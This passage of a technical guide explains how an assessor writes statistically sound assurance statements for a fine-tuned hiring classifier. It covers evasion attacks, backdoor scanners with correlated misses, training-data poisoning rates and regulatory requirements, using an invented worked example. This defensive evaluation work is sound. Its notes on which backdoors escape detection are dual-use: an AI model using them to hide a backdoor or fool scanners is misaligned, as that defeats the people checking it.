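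Both methods require each day's p-value to be valid whatever happened on earlier days. Reusing one set of reference answers breaks this condition, because an unusual set would distort every comparison in the same direction. If the model's weights are open, the assessor can generate new reference answers daily. For a closed model, the assessor must collect a reserve during the assessment and use a different part of it each day. At 250 reference answers a day, a year of monitoring requires about 91,000.

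## Writing an assurance statement for a deployed model

An assurance statement is the assessor's written conclusion about a model, along with the supporting evidence, error rates and assumptions. It has to combine the results of attack tests, backdoor scans, data reviews and identity checks, each of which supports a different claim. Laws and standards name some of the threats the statement should cover, but they leave the assessor to set the numbers.

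### What laws and standards require

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act is the central text for high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and some AI in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their technical solutions must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (the poisoning of pre-trained components) and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate and sets no numerical error rate.

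These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

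Harmonised standards could give "appropriate" a more precise meaning, because the Act presumes that a system conforming to them meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers the same attacks as Article 15. According to its scope, which appears in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the scope gives no figures. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the major European standards published or in development, and none of them is devoted to robustness.

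Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues define the attacks and intend their terms to inform later standards. Keller and colleagues (2026) cover the statistics of evaluation. According to NIST's *New Report*, their publication advises evaluators to define the quantity they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 provides background on existing assessment methods, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network. None of these texts sets a maximum attack success rate or miss rate.

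Other official guidance does not address the problem. A best-practice document on evaluations by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing (probing a system for weaknesses as an attacker would) and the interpretation of results.

In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues recommend that an "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before organisations deploy them in critical systems. They consider no single safeguard sufficient, so they also recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering at runtime, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They warn that even after someone removes a backdoor, nobody can be certain that the model is clean. An assessor can therefore report how far the attack success rate fell, but not that the backdoor is gone.

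### Planning the claims and the error budget

Suppose a private hospital group fine-tunes an open-weight language model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 past job applications. The resulting classifier either passes an application for a nursing post to a recruiter or rejects it. It must not pass on an application from someone who has no nursing licence. The hospital group asks an outside assessor for an assurance statement and provides the weights, the training data and the software.

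The assessor plans five claims before running any tests. Four of them rest on samples, so each has some probability of being wrong. If that probability is α₁ for the first claim, α₂ for the second and so on, then

P(all four claims are true) ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄).

Four separate 95% claims hold together with at least 80% confidence, a minimum reached if their errors never coincide. For 95% confidence overall, the assessor can divide the permitted 5% error equally, so each claim needs 98.75% confidence.

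Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the claims keeps overall confidence at 95% or higher, whether or not the claims are independent. Four independent claims at 95% each would hold together with 81.5% confidence. Reaching 95% overall would take 98.73% for each, slightly less than the 98.75% this rule requires. The assessor may also divide the 5% unequally and give a larger share to the claim that is most expensive to test. The division has to cover every planned claim, so an assessor who plans eight claims and reports the four with the best results still has to divide by eight.

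The table sets out the plan and the invented results.

| Claim | Threat model | Evidence | Result at 98.75% confidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | No attacker | 437 applications without a licence, none passed | Error rate below 1% | Future applicants resemble past ones |
| Evasion | Applicant may reword the text, add hidden text and submit 20 versions, but has no access to the weights | 10 of 500 applications passed at least once | Success rate at most 3.9% | Real attacks are no stronger than the tested one |
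| Backdoors | Someone planted one of three kinds of trigger before delivery | Scanner passed the model and caught all 60 planted backdoors | Miss rate at most 7.0% | A real backdoor resembles the planted ones |
| Training data | Someone added poisoned applications | Reviewers read 3,000 of 20,000 and found none | At most 26 poisoned applications | Reviewers recognise poison when they see it |
| Identity | Someone changes the files after the assessment | Hashes match every time the system starts | Negligible error | The check covers every file the system loads |

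The identity claim uses none of the 5%, because its probability of error is negligible.

### From evidence to numbers

For ordinary errors, the assessor draws archived applications at random, excluding any the hospital group used in training. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 437 error-free results at 98.75% confidence, compared with 299 at 95%. The AI Act contains no guidance on whether 1% is acceptable, so the hospital group has to consider the consequences. If 2,000 people without a licence apply each year, up to 20 of them could reach a recruiter, which may be tolerable if the recruiter also checks licences.

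The evasion test starts from 500 other archived applications. An automated attack edits each one, submits it, and edits it again after every rejection, up to 20 times. The classifier's output determines whether the attack has succeeded, so no correction for a judge's errors is needed. With 10 successes in 500, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 3.9%, compared with 3.4% for a claim made at 95% confidence. The assessor also has to show that the attack can find deliberately planted weaknesses.

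To measure the scanner's miss rate, the assessor makes 60 backdoored copies of the classifier, each with its own trigger and random seed. Twenty respond to a fixed phrase, 20 to a pair of phrases and 20 to a formatting pattern. The scanner catches all 60, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.0125^(1/60), or 7.0%, on the average miss rate. Each kind of trigger has only 20 copies, so the limit for any one kind is higher, at 19.7%. The probability that the hospital's model has a backdoor also depends on how common such backdoors are, so neither figure measures it.

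The data review supports a claim that is valid but too weak to be useful. If the dataset contained 27 poisoned applications, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 1.2% chance of missing them all, so the review rules out 27 or more. But the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning experiments on a model of this size predicts a success rate of about 70% for 26 poisoned examples among 20,000. Their task was different, so the prediction is only rough, but it is enough to prevent the assessor from concluding that the data contain too little poison to matter.

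To bring the predicted success rate down to about 10%, reviewers would have to read about 6,600 applications, enough to rule out the presence of more than 10 poisoned ones. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned application they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit after reading 3,000 applications rises from 26 poisoned applications to 34. The assessor can measure the share they recognise by mixing known poisoned examples into the review.

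### Wording the claims

An unsound claim usually begins as a sound one and loses its conditions when someone shortens it.

| Sound wording | Unsound wording |
|---|---|
| The classifier passes fewer than 1% of unlicensed applications like those in the archive. | The classifier is more than 99% accurate. |
| With 20 attempts per application, the tested attack succeeds at most 3.9% of the time. | Applicants can fool the classifier at most 3.9% of the time. |
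| The scan found no backdoor of the tested kinds. On these kinds, its average miss rate is at most 7.0%. | The model has not been corrupted. |
| Reviewers found no poisoned applications in a random sample of 3,000. The full set contains at most 26 that they would recognise. | The training data are clean. |
| At every start since the assessment, the loaded files have matched the recorded hashes. | The model is secure. |

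The claim "The model has not been corrupted" goes furthest beyond its evidence. It means that the model has no backdoor of any kind, including those that no efficient test can find, and that nobody tampered with it before the hospital group obtained it. The scan supports a claim about only three kinds of trigger, which the assessor can name.

A flag needs equally careful wording. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop weaknesses resembling backdoors by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. If the scanner had flagged the hospital's model, the assessor could have reported the flag, but not that someone had tampered with the model.

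The statement then needs a sentence about the claims as a group: "The first four claims were planned in advance and hold jointly with at least 95% confidence, if their assumptions are true." The condition about assumptions is essential because the 95% covers only sampling error.

The statement should also list what nobody tested, because a reader who sees only the five claims could easily assume they cover everything. In this example, the list includes the data used to pretrain the base model, other kinds of backdoors, and attackers who have the weights.

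### Passes from several scanners

The hospital group might suggest running a second scanner to strengthen the backdoor claim, but scanners that look for similar signs tend to fail on the same models. If each scanner missed 10% of the backdoors in the threat model and their misses were independent, 1% of those backdoors would get past two scanners and 0.1% would get past three. The more the scanners' misses overlap, the higher these rates would be.

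Let b be the share of backdoors that every scanner misses, and suppose that the scanners miss the remaining backdoors independently, each with probability m. The probability that k scanners all miss is

b + (1 − b) · mᵏ.

With b at 8% and m at 2.2%, each scanner alone misses 10%. Two scanners together miss 8.04%, and three miss 8.00%. Adding more scanners cannot bring the figure below 8%. If the assessor knows only that each of two scanners misses 10%, the probability that both miss could be anywhere between 0% and 10%.

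In the TrojAI programme, several teams built backdoor detectors, and evaluators tested them in a series of rounds on clean and backdoored models. The results suggest that variety among detectors helps, though not reliably. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team. However, when the teams stacked detectors, performance on held-out data varied. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models on which their developers had tuned them.

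Backdoors that work only some of the time may be one such weakness. In a 2024 round on language models, the organisers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed only a slight drop. Still, an assessor could not have predicted from the four perfect scores how the detectors would do on weaker backdoors.

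The assessor should run all the scanners on the same planted backdoors, including weak ones, and count how many escape every scanner. If none of 60 does, the upper limit on the joint miss rate, the share of backdoors that every scanner misses, is 7.0%. This is the same limit as for a single scanner that caught all 60. Supporting a limit of 1% would take 437 planted backdoors with none escaping, regardless of how many scanners there are. These limits apply only to an attacker who chooses backdoors the same way the assessor did, not to one who can test backdoors against all the scanners and pick one that they all miss.

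### Changes that void the statement

The statement describes one configuration, facing the attacks known on one date. Several changes can void all or part of it.

| Change | Claims to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, compressing or replacing the weights | Ordinary errors, evasion, backdoors, and training data if there are new examples |
| New system prompt or tool | Ordinary errors, evasion, backdoors |
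| New published attack on inputs | Evasion |
| New kind of backdoor, or a published way to evade the scanner | Backdoors |
| Different applicants or a new application form | Ordinary errors, evasion |
| Evidence that an outsider had access to the training data | Training data, backdoors |

The first two changes also require a new list of hashes.

Small changes to a system can have large effects. Ordinary reinforcement learning greatly strengthened the backdoors in Zhang's experiments, and Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that worked only when the agent had a particular tool. A legal threshold such as "significant changes" in a system's design may not cover a new prompt or tool, so the statement should list its own conditions.

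Fine-tuning invalidates an earlier passing scan, but it does not clear a model that failed. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind TrojAI, warns on its official *TrojAI* programme page that backdoors may persist when someone adapts a published model for another use. If the scanner flags the base model, the hospital group cannot assume that its own fine-tuning has fixed it.

When a stronger attack is published, the old result still holds for the tested attack, which succeeds at most 3.9% of the time. But that figure no longer indicates what applicants can achieve, so the assessor has to run the new attack, preferably on new applications. Using new applications matters most if the hospital group has since trained the classifier to reject the 10 original applications that got through. A perfect score on the original 500 would then show that the classifier had learned those cases,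 and would be poor evidence about others.

Frequent updates also raise the chance that at least one statement is wrong. If the assessor issues a new statement every month, each with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all 12 are correct is only 40%. To keep 95% confidence for the whole year, each statement needs 99.58% confidence, and each of its four sampled claims needs about 99.9%. For ordinary errors, that raises the number of clean results needed each month from 437 to 684.
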